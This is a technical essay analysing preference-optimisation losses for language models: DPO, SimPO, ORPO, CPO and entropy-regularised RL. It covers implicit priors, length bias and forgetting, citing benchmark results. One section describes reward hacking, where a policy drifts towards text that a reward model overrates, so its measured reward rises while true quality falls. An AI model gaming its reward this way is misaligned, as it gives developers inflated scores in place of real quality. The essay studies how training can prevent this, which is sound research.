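Σ π(y) [r(y) − (α/|y|) log π(y)]

Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities add to one, gives

r(y) = (α/|y|) log π(y) + α/|y| + λ

Now λ is the same for every response and cancels properly. The difference in reward between the two responses is SimPO's difference, with α in place of its β, plus

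α(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

SimPO omits this term. For α = 2, the term is a negligible −0.01 when the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. It matters only for very short answers. If the preferred answer has one token and the rejected one has 20, it is 1.9. The length-normalised reading of SimPO's reward is therefore a good approximation for ordinary chat responses.

But the prior in this reading is not uniform. If every response earns the same reward, the solution has the form

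π(y) = exp(−1 − c|y|/α)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add to one. All responses of a given length are equally likely, but each extra token lowers the probability by the same factor. Such a prior is uniform within each length but not across lengths. Unlike a fully uniform prior, it needs no cap on length.

### The margin is not a prior

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, offer a different route from DPO to SimPO. They replace the reference model in DPO with a uniform distribution U and identify the target margin as

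γ = β(log U(y_w) − log U(y_l))

If U is uniform over responses, this is zero. If U is uniform over tokens, as their wording suggests, it is a multiple of the difference in length, and dividing each log probability by the length of its response makes it zero too. Neither reading produces a positive constant.

Wu and colleagues anticipate the question and reply that the two responses have different selection probabilities because a reward model scored one above the other. That explains why one response received the label "preferred", but a distribution that gives that response more probability is not uniform. They also concede that SimPO's assumption of a uniform reference lacks a solid theoretical foundation.

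No prior, uniform or not, can supply a fixed positive margin for every pair. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. If the prior's log probability is γ higher for A than for B, and γ higher for B than for C, then it is 2γ higher for A than for C, not the γ that a fixed margin requires.

The margin is also inconsistent with the probability model behind the proof. Under Bradley–Terry, the probabilities of the two possible choices add to one. With γ = 1.6 and equal rewards, SimPO's formula gives each choice a probability of σ(−1.6) = 0.17, and the two add to 0.34. In the first version of their paper, Çağatan and Akgün claim that SimPO inherits DPO's consistency under Bradley–Terry, but this holds only without the margin.

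Suppose many annotators compare two responses and 73% choose the same one. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which is the correct difference. With a margin of γ = 1.6, the loss is lowest when they differ by 2.18. The margin exaggerates preferences, although two equally popular responses still get equal rewards.

### ORPO is anchored to the preferred responses

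ORPO departs further from the proof, because an entropy bonus does not produce the token-averaged log odds in its preference term. For single-token responses, one can work backwards from the log odds to a regulariser that makes them the implicit reward, which is the ordinary entropy plus −Σ(1 − π(y)) log(1 − π(y)). But this would explain only the preference term, and most of ORPO's loss is the supervised term.

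When responses have equal lengths, minimising the supervised term alone, the average of −log π(y_w), makes the policy match the distribution of preferred responses in the data. In the three-response example, if annotators judge pairs drawn from the reference model, this distribution is 0.602 for the plain response, 0.383 for the helpful one and 0.015 for the garbled one. The garbled response remains rare without a reference model in the loss because the model that generated the data rarely produced it.

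The data need not come from the model being trained. UltraFeedback, which Hong and colleagues used for ORPO, contains four answers to each prompt from different language models, scored by GPT-4, according to Liu and colleagues. They use a version in which the preferred response is the highest-scoring answer. A supervised term on these data pulls the policy towards the best answers of other models. This could be better than staying close to a weak fine-tuned model, but it gives no protection on prompts unlike those in the dataset.

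The same reasoning applies to CPO, whose preference term has a uniform prior but whose supervised term pulls the policy towards the preferred translations. If all rewards were equal and annotators chose at random, the preferred translations would have the same distribution as all the translations in the data. The supervised term would then pull the policy towards that distribution rather than the uniform one.

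### What the losses recover from unlimited comparisons

If annotators compare every pair of responses many times, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy can represent any distribution, then each loss is lowest when its predicted choice rates equal the true ones. Under these conditions, DPO recovers the tilted reference, as RLHF does. The plain reference-free loss is lowest when α log π(y) = r(y) + constant, so π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), with no reference factor.

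With α = β = 1, these are the two policies from the three-response example, which assign the garbled response probabilities of 0.029 and 0.547. They are identical as preference models, and both predict that annotators will choose the helpful response over the garbled one 38% of the time.

More data would not close this gap, because the policy would still have to learn fluency from the comparisons. For 20-token responses, that requires the reward advantage of about 156α calculated earlier.

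### What they recover when annotators compare only two responses

Preference datasets contain a few responses to each prompt, often just two. Suppose annotators compare only the plain response A and the helpful response B, and choose B 73% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when

π(B)/π(A) = (0.29/0.70) · e = 1.13

and the plain reference-free loss is lowest when the ratio is e, or 2.72. Neither loss mentions the garbled response C. The policy could give C a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 without changing either loss, provided that the ratio of B to A stayed the same.

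The effect on C then depends on how training proceeds. Suppose a toy policy has one adjustable score per response and gets probabilities by exponentiating and normalising the scores. If it starts at the reference model and is trained by gradient descent, the score of C never changes, because both losses depend only on the difference between the scores of A and B.

| Comparisons | Loss | A (plain) | B (helpful) | C (garbled) |
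|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | DPO | 0.457 | 0.514 | 0.029 |
| All pairs | Plain reference-free | 0.122 | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| A and B only | DPO | 0.465 | 0.524 | 0.011 |
| A and B only | Plain reference-free | 0.266 | 0.724 | 0.010 |
| A and B only | CPO | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |

With partial comparisons, the plain reference-free loss keeps C at 1%, about the same as DPO. The uniform prior affects only the ratio between the responses that annotators compared. For every other response, the starting model takes the place of the prior, even though the loss doesn't include it. This helps explain how a model can remain fluent after training with a loss whose theoretical optimum is mostly gibberish.

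CPO's supervised term does determine the probability of C. It raises the probability of the preferred responses and so lowers that of all the others, and C is never preferred because annotators never see it. At the optimum, C has zero probability. This is desirable for a garbled response, but an excellent response missing from the data would also get zero probability.

Retention is less reliable in a language model than in the toy policy, because a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so training on A and B can also raise or lower the probability of C. Reference-free losses also lack a term like RLHF's KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model throughout training. This difference matters most in online training, where Çağatan and Akgün found that an entropy bonus did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

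### Testing the priors with the same loss

Liu and colleagues compared three priors without adding a margin, length normalisation or a supervised term. They started from a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained it on UltraFeedback for three epochs. One run used ordinary DPO, another used the plain reference-free loss, and a third used the probability of the prompt given the response as the implicit reward. By Bayes' rule, the third run is equivalent to DPO with the unconditional probability of the response as the reference, so its prior favours fluent text but does not depend on the prompt.

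The starting model scored 7.6 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2. The best scores were 12.8 with the uniform prior, 13.6 with the unconditional prior and 16.3 with the usual reference model. ORPO had a published score of 14.7 in a comparable setting. DPO's advantage depended on tuning, since it scored only 14.0 at the common setting of β = 0.1.

The ordering supports the reference model, but the experiment covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues report each method at its best weight on the same benchmark. The experiment also does not compare the three theoretical optima. The best weight for the plain loss was α = 100. At that temperature, fluent 20-token responses would need a reward advantage of about 15,600 to make up half of a maximum entropy policy's output. The trained model still answered questions better than the model it started from, so it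 must have been far from that optimum.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the large weight worked because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. The pairwise formula offers a more specific explanation. To match a 73% preference for one response, the policy's log probability for that response must exceed the alternative's by 0.01 when α = 100 and by 100 when α = 0.01. With a large α, the loss therefore levels off soon after the policy ranks the pair correctly, which limits how far training moves the model.

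### Does DPO itself match RLHF?

The comparison so far assumes that DPO recovers the tilted reference when the data are sufficient. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute this. They claim that the two methods optimise the same objective only if every pair in the data satisfies

reference margin > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

This condition means that the tilted reference gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the example, the pair B and A satisfies it narrowly, with a reference margin of −0.88 and a threshold of −1. The pair C and A does not satisfy it, because the reference margin of −4.25 is below the threshold of −1.5. Annotators prefer C, but the tilted reference still makes A more likely.

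Yang and colleagues argue that when the condition fails, RLHF converges to a policy that ranks the rejected response higher, while DPO keeps raising the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Their proof starts from the tilted reference and shows that raising this relative probability lowers the DPO loss. But the calculation counts only one order of preference for the pair, and with a single recorded choice the loss always falls as the relative probability rises, whether or not the condition holds.

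Under Bradley–Terry, when many annotators compare the same two responses, some choose y_w and others choose y_l. Let q = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) be the share who choose y_w. When the policy equals the tilted reference, DPO also predicts that y_w is chosen with probability q. The choices for y_w then push its relative probability up in proportion to q(1 − q), and the choices for y_l push it down in proportion to (1 − q)q. These cancel whatever the sign of the reference margin, so with unlimited comparisons DPO recovers the tilted reference even for pairs that violate the condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra of DPO's derivation does not depend on the condition.

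Their argument is more relevant to real datasets, which often record one choice per pair. Neither DPO's loss nor the plain reference-free loss has a minimum on such a pair, so with either loss the result depends on when training stops.

When only some pairs of responses are compared, Yang and colleagues also require the comparisons for each prompt to form a connected graph, in which a chain of compared pairs joins any two responses. Correct ratios within pairs then lead to a correct policy. For example, if annotators compare A with B and B with C, the ratio of A to C follows. Yang and colleagues consider this requirement realistic for datasets with reasonable coverage. But two responses to a prompt form a connected graph by themselves, and comparing them gives no information about the many responses outside it. To determine the whole policy, the graph has to include every response that could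 receive substantial probability.

The condition is still useful for describing how often the reference model outweighs the annotators. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate it. Divided by β, the reward differences behind this figure average only 0.20, which implies that annotators would choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.7, so most violations are pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected response. Stronger preferences would reduce the share of violations, but not by much. If the margins are roughly normally distributed and annotators choose the preferred response 73% of the time, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition.

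They also tested deliberately bad reference models, made by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran preference training on the rest. DPO scored 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, constrained preference optimisation, scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3. Their method adds a margin to DPO and is unrelated to contrastive preference optimisation. The bad model was both the reference and the starting point for training, so the experiment does not show how much each role contributed to DPO's low scores.

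A uniform prior always satisfies the condition, because its reference margin is zero. The plain reference-free loss therefore has an optimum that ranks every pair as most annotators do, including C above A. Yang and colleagues say that SimPO avoids the problem by dropping the reference model, but is a heuristic that is not equivalent to a KL-regularised objective. SimPO's full loss does lack this equivalence, but because of its margin rather than because it drops the reference model. The plain loss also has no reference model, and it is exactly equivalent to maximising reward with a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution.

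## What controls response length without a reference model

A language model ends its response by producing an end-of-sequence token, which has its own probability at every position. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) explains that researchers introduced this token so that a model would define a proper probability distribution over strings of every length. Unlike a uniform prior, a pretrained model has learned where to stop, so the token's probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high after a complete answer.

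### Why a uniform prior favours length

If the prior is uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a response stops with probability 1/50,000 at each position, regardless of the preceding tokens. The average response is 50,000 tokens long, and only 1% of responses end within 500 tokens. A prior that is uniform over whole responses, such as the one implied by the plain reference-free loss, puts even more weight on long responses. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by 50,000, so if length is capped, all but about one in 50,000 responses have the maximum length.

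Without a cap, the maximum entropy problem has no solution. If no reward is below r_min, then

Z = Σ exp(r(y)/α) ≥ exp(r_min/α) · Σ 50,000^T

where the last sum runs over all lengths T. Its terms keep growing, so Z is infinite for every α. The objective has the same problem. A policy that chooses uniformly among all strings of T tokens has an entropy of T log 50,000, or 10.8T nats, so E[r] + αH is at least r_min + 10.8αT, which has no upper limit. With a reference model as the prior, Z stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

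A reward that rules out gibberish would not be enough to control length, because the number of fluent responses grows exponentially with length. At the illustrative 3 nats per token, there are e^(3T) fluent responses of T tokens. If they all earn the same reward minus a penalty of c per token, their total weight is proportional to exp((3 − c/α)T), which shrinks with length only if c is greater than 3α. Just above that threshold, a tiny change in the penalty can double the average length, from about 100 tokens at c = 3.01α to 200 at c = 3.005α. A reference model supplies the penalty automatically, because its log probability falls by about 3 nats with each extra token of fluent text. This cancels the growth in the number of responses, so the reference model's stopping probabilities determine how long responses tend to be.

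The same effect appears when a policy generates its own training responses. At 3 nats per token, a policy that writes 200 tokens has 300 nats more entropy than one that writes 100. Çağatan and Akgün note that a policy can raise the entropy term just by writing more, and that a reference model counteracts this. Under a KL penalty, extra tokens add nothing to the penalty if the policy gives them the same probabilities as the reference model. In their online experiments, they therefore divide the entropy term by response length, which would give the two policies in the example equal bonuses.

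### How length enters a preference loss

Offline preference losses never compute the policy's entropy. Length affects them through the total log probability, which falls with every token. If a preferred response has 200 tokens and a rejected one has 100, both with an average log probability of −1 per token, their totals are −200 and −100. With α = 0.1, the quantity inside σ in the plain reference-free loss is −10, so the pair counts as badly misranked. If the rejected response's log probability stays fixed, the preferred response's average must rise to −0.5 for the totals to be equal.

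If the shorter response is preferred, the quantity is +10 and the gradient is almost zero, so a model trained with the plain loss learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response is preferred. Under DPO, the quantity starts at zero for both pairs, so they start with equal influence.

Meng and colleagues observed this asymmetry after training SimPO without length normalisation. When the preferred response was shorter than the rejected one, the model still gave it a lower average log probability. With normalisation, the model gave the preferred response the higher average regardless of the difference in length.

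### Output length under three priors

When Liu and colleagues compared the three priors on Mistral 7B, they also recorded the length of the answers.

| Prior in the loss | AlpacaEval 2 score (length-controlled) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 7.57 | 205 |
| Reference model (DPO) | 16.25 | 359 |
| Language model that does not see the prompt | 13.63 | 389 |
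| Uniform (plain reference-free loss) | 12.84 | 745 |

All three losses lengthened the answers, but the plain loss more than tripled their length. A language model that could not see the prompt controlled length almost as well as the usual reference model. This suggests that general knowledge of how text continues and ends is enough to prevent most of the extra length.

At the plain loss's best weight, α = 100, the quantity inside σ for the pair above would be −10,000, so the gradient would stay near its maximum until the totals were almost equal. This may explain much of the extra length. In one example, a user asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, and the model trained with the plain loss added six suggested topping combinations.

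Liu and colleagues traced the change to the end-of-sequence token. DPO reduced its probability more than that of any other token that occurred at least 100 times. A smaller β reduced it further and generally made the outputs longer. They also compared the token's log probability after preferred and rejected responses. The plain loss gave the token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but separated the two cases less clearly. They conclude that the KL constraint helps stabilise the model's behaviour. However, they averaged these statistics over several values of the weight, so the comparison includes poorly tuned models as well as the best ones.

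Small changes to the logit of the end-of-sequence token can have large effects on response length. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), which studies image captioning, changes output length by adding a constant b to this logit at every step. This multiplies the odds of stopping by exp(b). For example, a model that stops at the end of each paragraph with probability 1/2 writes two paragraphs on average. With b = −2.3, the odds of stopping fall from even to about 1 to 10, and the average rises to about eleven paragraphs.

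### Removing length normalisation from SimPO

Without length normalisation, SimPO becomes the plain reference-free loss with a fixed margin. Meng and colleagues tested this version in two settings. Each cell gives the result with normalisation, then without it.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.5% / 11.9% | 32.1% / 19.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2, average length | 1,868 / 2,345 | 2,193 / 2,067 |
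| Arena-Hard, win rate | 16.6% / 9.4% | 21.0% / 16.3% |
| Arena-Hard, average length | 699 / 851 | 539 / 679 |

(These lengths are on a different scale from those of Liu and colleagues.)

Removing length normalisation reduced quality more than removing the margin did, and Meng and colleagues report that the model then wrote long, repetitive passages. Length cannot explain the whole loss, because on AlpacaEval 2 the Mistral-Instruct model wrote slightly shorter answers without normalisation and still scored 13 points lower. One possible reason is that no longer dividing by length also gives the total log probability far more weight, unless the developer lowers β to compensate.

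Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's average log probability per token and its length. A value of 1 would mean that the longer of two responses always had the higher average. On held-out responses, the correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The starting model's correlation was close to that of full SimPO. By this measure, normalisation reduces the length effect more than the reference model does.

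The correlation is a poor guide to how much a model writes, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. These are the average lengths on AlpacaEval 2:

| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | CPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,475 | 1,827 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,022 | 3,245 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,628 | 2,495 | 1,795 |
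| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,888 | 2,166 | 1,825 |

SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. CPO, which has neither a reference model nor normalisation, produced the longest answers in three of the four. ORPO's lengths were within 3% of DPO's except in Mistral-Instruct, so a loss without a reference model can keep answers about as short as DPO's. ORPO has both normalisation and a supervised term, and the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

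As further evidence that SimPO does not exploit length, Meng and colleagues say that its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is consistently higher than its raw win rate. Their own results contradict this for Mistral-Instruct, where the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings. SimPO's higher scores show that its answers were better than DPO's, but not that it controls length more tightly.

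### Length bias in DPO

The reference model cancels differences in length that exist before training, but DPO's implicit reward is still a sum over tokens. If training raises every token's log probability by 0.01, a 200-token response gains 2 nats and a 100-token response gains 1. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says that this reward tends to increase with length and so favours needlessly long answers. This happens only when the average change per token is positive. Liu and colleagues found that DPO generally lowers token probabilities, in which case a longer response can lose more reward than a shorter one.

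The data seem to matter at least as much. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives average response lengths for two of the datasets behind the SimPO experiments. In the UltraFeedback pairs used for Llama-3-Base, preferred responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the pairs that Llama-3-Instruct generated itself, the averages were 357 and 366. DPO made Llama-3-Base's answers 46% longer and Llama-3-Instruct's 2% shorter. In both cases, answers became longer or shorter as the preferred responses were longer or shorter than the rejected ones, although Llama-3-Base also started with much shorter answers.

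Adding length normalisation to DPO helped only where the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones. In Mistral-Base, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.0, almost the same as SimPO's 21.5. In Mistral-Instruct, where preferred and rejected responses were similar in length, the score fell from 26.8 to 21.7. Normalisation can therefore account for nearly all of SimPO's lead over DPO in Mistral-Base, but it doesn't improve results on every dataset.

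*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes likelihoods so that length has less influence. It reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's with better performance, so at least some of the length that DPO adds is unnecessary.

SimPO's normalisation, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends as a direct remedy for length bias, removes only the arithmetic effect of adding up more tokens. If annotators like long answers and choose one over an equally good shorter one, a model trained with the normalised loss still learns to favour the longer answer.

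Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show that comparisons cannot distinguish a reward that truly favours length from a bias towards length that all annotators share, because both predict the same choices. Their method gives annotators a separate bias parameter, but something else has to fix how often the trained policy writes long answers, by default the reference model's own rate. In experiments with real annotators and models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, the method removed about half of DPO's lengthening without lowering judged quality.

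Their analysis also shows why a weak KL penalty makes the problem worse. If bias adds c to the reward for long answers, the optimal policy's odds of writing one rise by a factor of exp(c/β). If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, c = 0.2, and the odds rise about sevenfold at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about 500 million at β = 0.01. Training stops far short of that optimum, but the calculation agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a smaller β leads to longer outputs.

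Reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models and found that newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, often penalise them. Some prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Training a language model on their judgements could make its answers too short, whether or not the loss uses a reference model.

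### Side effects of normalisation

Dividing by length gives each token of a shorter response more weight. When the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SimPO lowers the log probability of each rejected token twice as strongly as it raises that of each preferred token. This includes the end-of-sequence tokens, so the loss discourages stopping at 100 tokens more strongly than it encourages stopping at 200. If the shorter response is preferred instead, the loss encourages the early stop more strongly than it discourages the late one.

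Studies of online reinforcement learning for reasoning models describe a similar effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that also divides by length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that this favours short outputs when training uses only correct answers and long outputs when it uses only incorrect ones. The two effects roughly balance in GRPO, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). But in a related method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), correct answers dominate the gradient and responses tend to become steadily shorter.

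GSPO also normalises by length the ratio that corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the responses. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that this hides large differences. If the average log ratio is 0.01 per token, the true ratio is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token response, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. Unlike SimPO, these methods do not always pair a preferred response with a rejected one, so the results suggest a possible problem for preference losses but are not direct evidence of one.

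SimPO can also shorten answers when that is the aim. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) uses it to reduce the length of reasoning on GSM8K and on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, incorrect answers shrank much more than correct ones.

Some of these side effects depend on which quantity is divided by length. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the total log ratio inside a squared error and divides the whole error by length. A 100-token response then contributes ten times as much loss as a 1,000-token response with the same error, but the optimal policy stays the same because every error is zero at the optimum, regardless of weight. SimPO divides the log probability itself, which changes the policy the loss favours.

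A developer can also train the stopping decision directly. *REFA* (2024) adds a term to a reference-free loss that raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the point where each training response ends. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, increasing the weight on this term shortened the answers but did not steadily raise or lower their quality. The developer still has to decide how long answers should be, whereas a reference model supplies a default length that varies with the prompt.

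## What stops the policy from drifting and exploiting the reward

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and is least reliable on text unlike the responses in them. If training moves the policy towards text that the reward model scores too highly, the measured reward rises while the true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. RLHF uses the KL penalty to limit it. Methods without a reference model need another restraint, and the obvious candidate is the entropy bonus that corresponds to a uniform prior.

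### Online training with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün compared the KL penalty and the entropy bonus in online training. They used open Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The policy summarized Reddit posts from TL;DR, a dataset that includes human-written summaries, in up to 53 tokens, and a reward model scored the results. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) then updated the policy by comparing each summary's reward with the average reward of the other summaries sampled for the same post. After training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's summaries against the human ones.

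The runs differed in what they added to the reward model's score r(y):

- **KL penalty:** r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]
- **Entropy bonus:** r(y) − (α/|y|) log π(y)

Çağatan and Akgün set β to 0.05 and tried six values of α between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimised at every α | Stable at 10⁻⁷, better than the starting model |
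| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at every α at both 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, no better than the starting model |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

At 2.8 billion parameters, no entropy setting worked, even with a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than the one at which the KL penalty kept training stable. At 1 billion, the low learning rate was enough to keep runs stable without the entropy bonus, since setting α to zero gave similar win rates. The entropy bonus shrank during the stable runs and grew during the overoptimised ones.

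KL divergence from the starting model did not predict the failures. The 1B and 6.9B policies moved away steadily without collapsing immediately, while the 2.8B policy was already badly overoptimised at a similar divergence. A divergence that is safe for one model may be too large for another, so a developer who uses a KL penalty has to tune it for each model.

The two regularisers were not equally strong. For a 50-token summary, α = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.01 on the total log probability, a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. At α = 0.01 the weight is 0.0002, so that run had almost no regularisation. The failures at small α therefore show mainly that the 2.8B model needed some regularisation, and only the runs with larger α test whether entropy can provide it.

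The first of two further experiments tested whether the policy failed because it took steps that were too large. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates, so tighter clipping should have helped if step size was the cause. Çağatan and Akgün cut the clipping range for the 2.8B model from 0.2 to 0.0001, but the divergence between successive policies still grew and the policy still overoptimised. With the KL penalty, that divergence stayed bounded under ordinary clipping.

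They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded low entropy. For the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed, training was now stable at weights of 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, the win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. A weight of 0.01 restrained the policy too little, and weights of 0.2 or more stopped it from improving.

This result is less surprising given that the policy starts training as the reference model. At first, the reversed term, (α/|y|) log π(y), is therefore proportional to log π_ref(y), the part of the KL penalty that favours plausible text. As training continues, log π(y) changes with the policy, so the term gives less protection against drift.

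For the 2.8B model, no weight on the reversed term gave a stable improvement. The lowest weight stalled learning and weights of 0.1 or more led to overoptimisation, the opposite order from the 1B model. The low-weight result seems more likely to be due to chance than to entropy. If a summary's average log probability is −1 per token, the ordinary and reversed rewards differ by only 0.02 at a weight of 0.01, while the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1. Yet at that weight the run with the ordinary reward overoptimised and the run with the reversed reward stalled.

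Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with only one random seed, and they acknowledge that single runs cannot rule out ordinary variation. Chance might explain why the middle-sized model was the least stable, a result nobody has explained. The failure across all six values of α is harder to attribute to chance. The study covers only one task, with models that are small by current standards and an AI judge in place of people. They tried to add a second dataset, Anthropic's HH comparisons, but gave up when DPO failed to beat the fine-tuned starting model there. They also describe their account of the mechanism as correlational, since rising entropy could be a symptom of overoptimisation rather than its cause.

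### Does entropy provide a restoring force?

Çağatan and Akgün argue that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus has no such restoring force and raises the reward of any response whose probability shrinks. But raising that reward is a restoring force, because it makes the policy write a response more often when it has nearly stopped writing it. The entropy objective has a unique optimum, π ∝ exp(r/α), and the bonus pulls the policy towards it from every direction, so the problem is where that optimum lies rather than the lack of a restoring force.

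We can see the difference in the three-response example by adding the regulariser to each response's reward, with α = β = 1, and subtracting the total for the helpful response B from the total for the garbled response C. Training shifts the odds from B to C if the result is positive, and back towards B if it is negative.

| Current policy (A, B, C) | C minus B with the entropy bonus | C minus B with the KL penalty |
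|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 (the reference model) | +3.87 | +0.50 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.97 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | −4.09 | −7.45 |

When the garbled response has 98% of the probability, both regularisers push its probability down strongly. The entropy bonus prevents collapse onto a single response, as its defenders claim, but it stops lowering the garbled response's probability at about 55%, the optimum for the uniform prior. At the reference model, where training starts, the entropy bonus pushes the policy hard towards the garbled response. Only 0.50 of the total push of 3.87 comes from the reward model's error, and the rest is a bonus for being rare. The KL penalty adds nothing there because the policy has not yet moved.

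For text, the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards random tokens. Under Çağatan and Akgün's formula, a policy that writes fluent text at the illustrative 3 nats per token receives an average bonus of 3α, while one that chooses tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 receives 10.8α. With α = 0.5 the gap is 3.9, so the objective favours the random policy unless the reward model scores gibberish about four standard deviations below fluent text. With α = 0.01 the gap is 0.08, and the bonus hardly affects training. Raising α only strengthens the pull towards random tokens, whereas raising β strengthens the pull towards text that the fine-tuned model would write.

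This could explain why entropy rose in the overoptimised runs, at least for larger values of α, but it cannot explain the failures at α = 0.01. Errors in the reward model must have been the main cause of those failures.

### Why SimPO works offline

SimPO is roughly the offline counterpart of the objective that failed in these experiments, yet it produces good chat models, partly because offline training removes a feedback loop. An online policy may write a garbled summary that the reward model overrates. Training then makes the policy write more such summaries, which earn more undeserved reward. SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses from competent models, so the policy cannot search for the scorer's mistakes by generating new responses.

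This protects against exploitation more than against drift, because the loss does not depend on responses that no comparison covers. SimPO limits drift mainly by starting from a fine-tuned model and using a low learning rate. Meng and colleagues also credit preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and language models' general ability to learn from new data without losing old knowledge.

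Meng and colleagues report low KL divergence in the Mistral-Base setting. Raising β reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, though more for DPO. A smaller β gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the larger divergence, and Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may bring little benefit.

However, they measured the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set, not on the policy's own responses as RLHF's penalty does. This measurement would miss the change if a policy assigned much the same probabilities to preferred responses as before while generating quite different ones. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO properly, but they warn that without regularisation towards a reference model, it could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

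Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO on the same task. SimPO overoptimised at every target margin they tried, more so at larger margins, and the log probabilities of the training responses fell sharply. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well. Offline data alone therefore did not stop the policy from drifting, and a low learning rate helped limit the drift, as the reference model does in DPO.

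A low learning rate is a crude substitute for a reference model because it slows useful changes as much as harmful ones. It also only delays drift, since small steps in a bad direction will take the policy far if training goes on long enough. The SimPO experiments used a single pass over the data.

### What the models forgot

A policy can also lose abilities that the preference data do not test. Meng and colleagues ran their models on the GSM8K mathematics problems before and after preference training:

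| Setting | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

SimPO lost 5 to 18 points in mathematics in every setting. But DPO lost 6 to 19 points in three of the four, so having a reference model in the loss did not preserve mathematical ability. CPO and ORPO have no reference model, yet neither lost more than about 4 points, and both gained in the two Base settings. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's results largely to its supervised term, which CPO also has. However, CPO and ORPO also improved less on the chat benchmarks, so their smaller losses in mathematics may instead be due to changing the model less.

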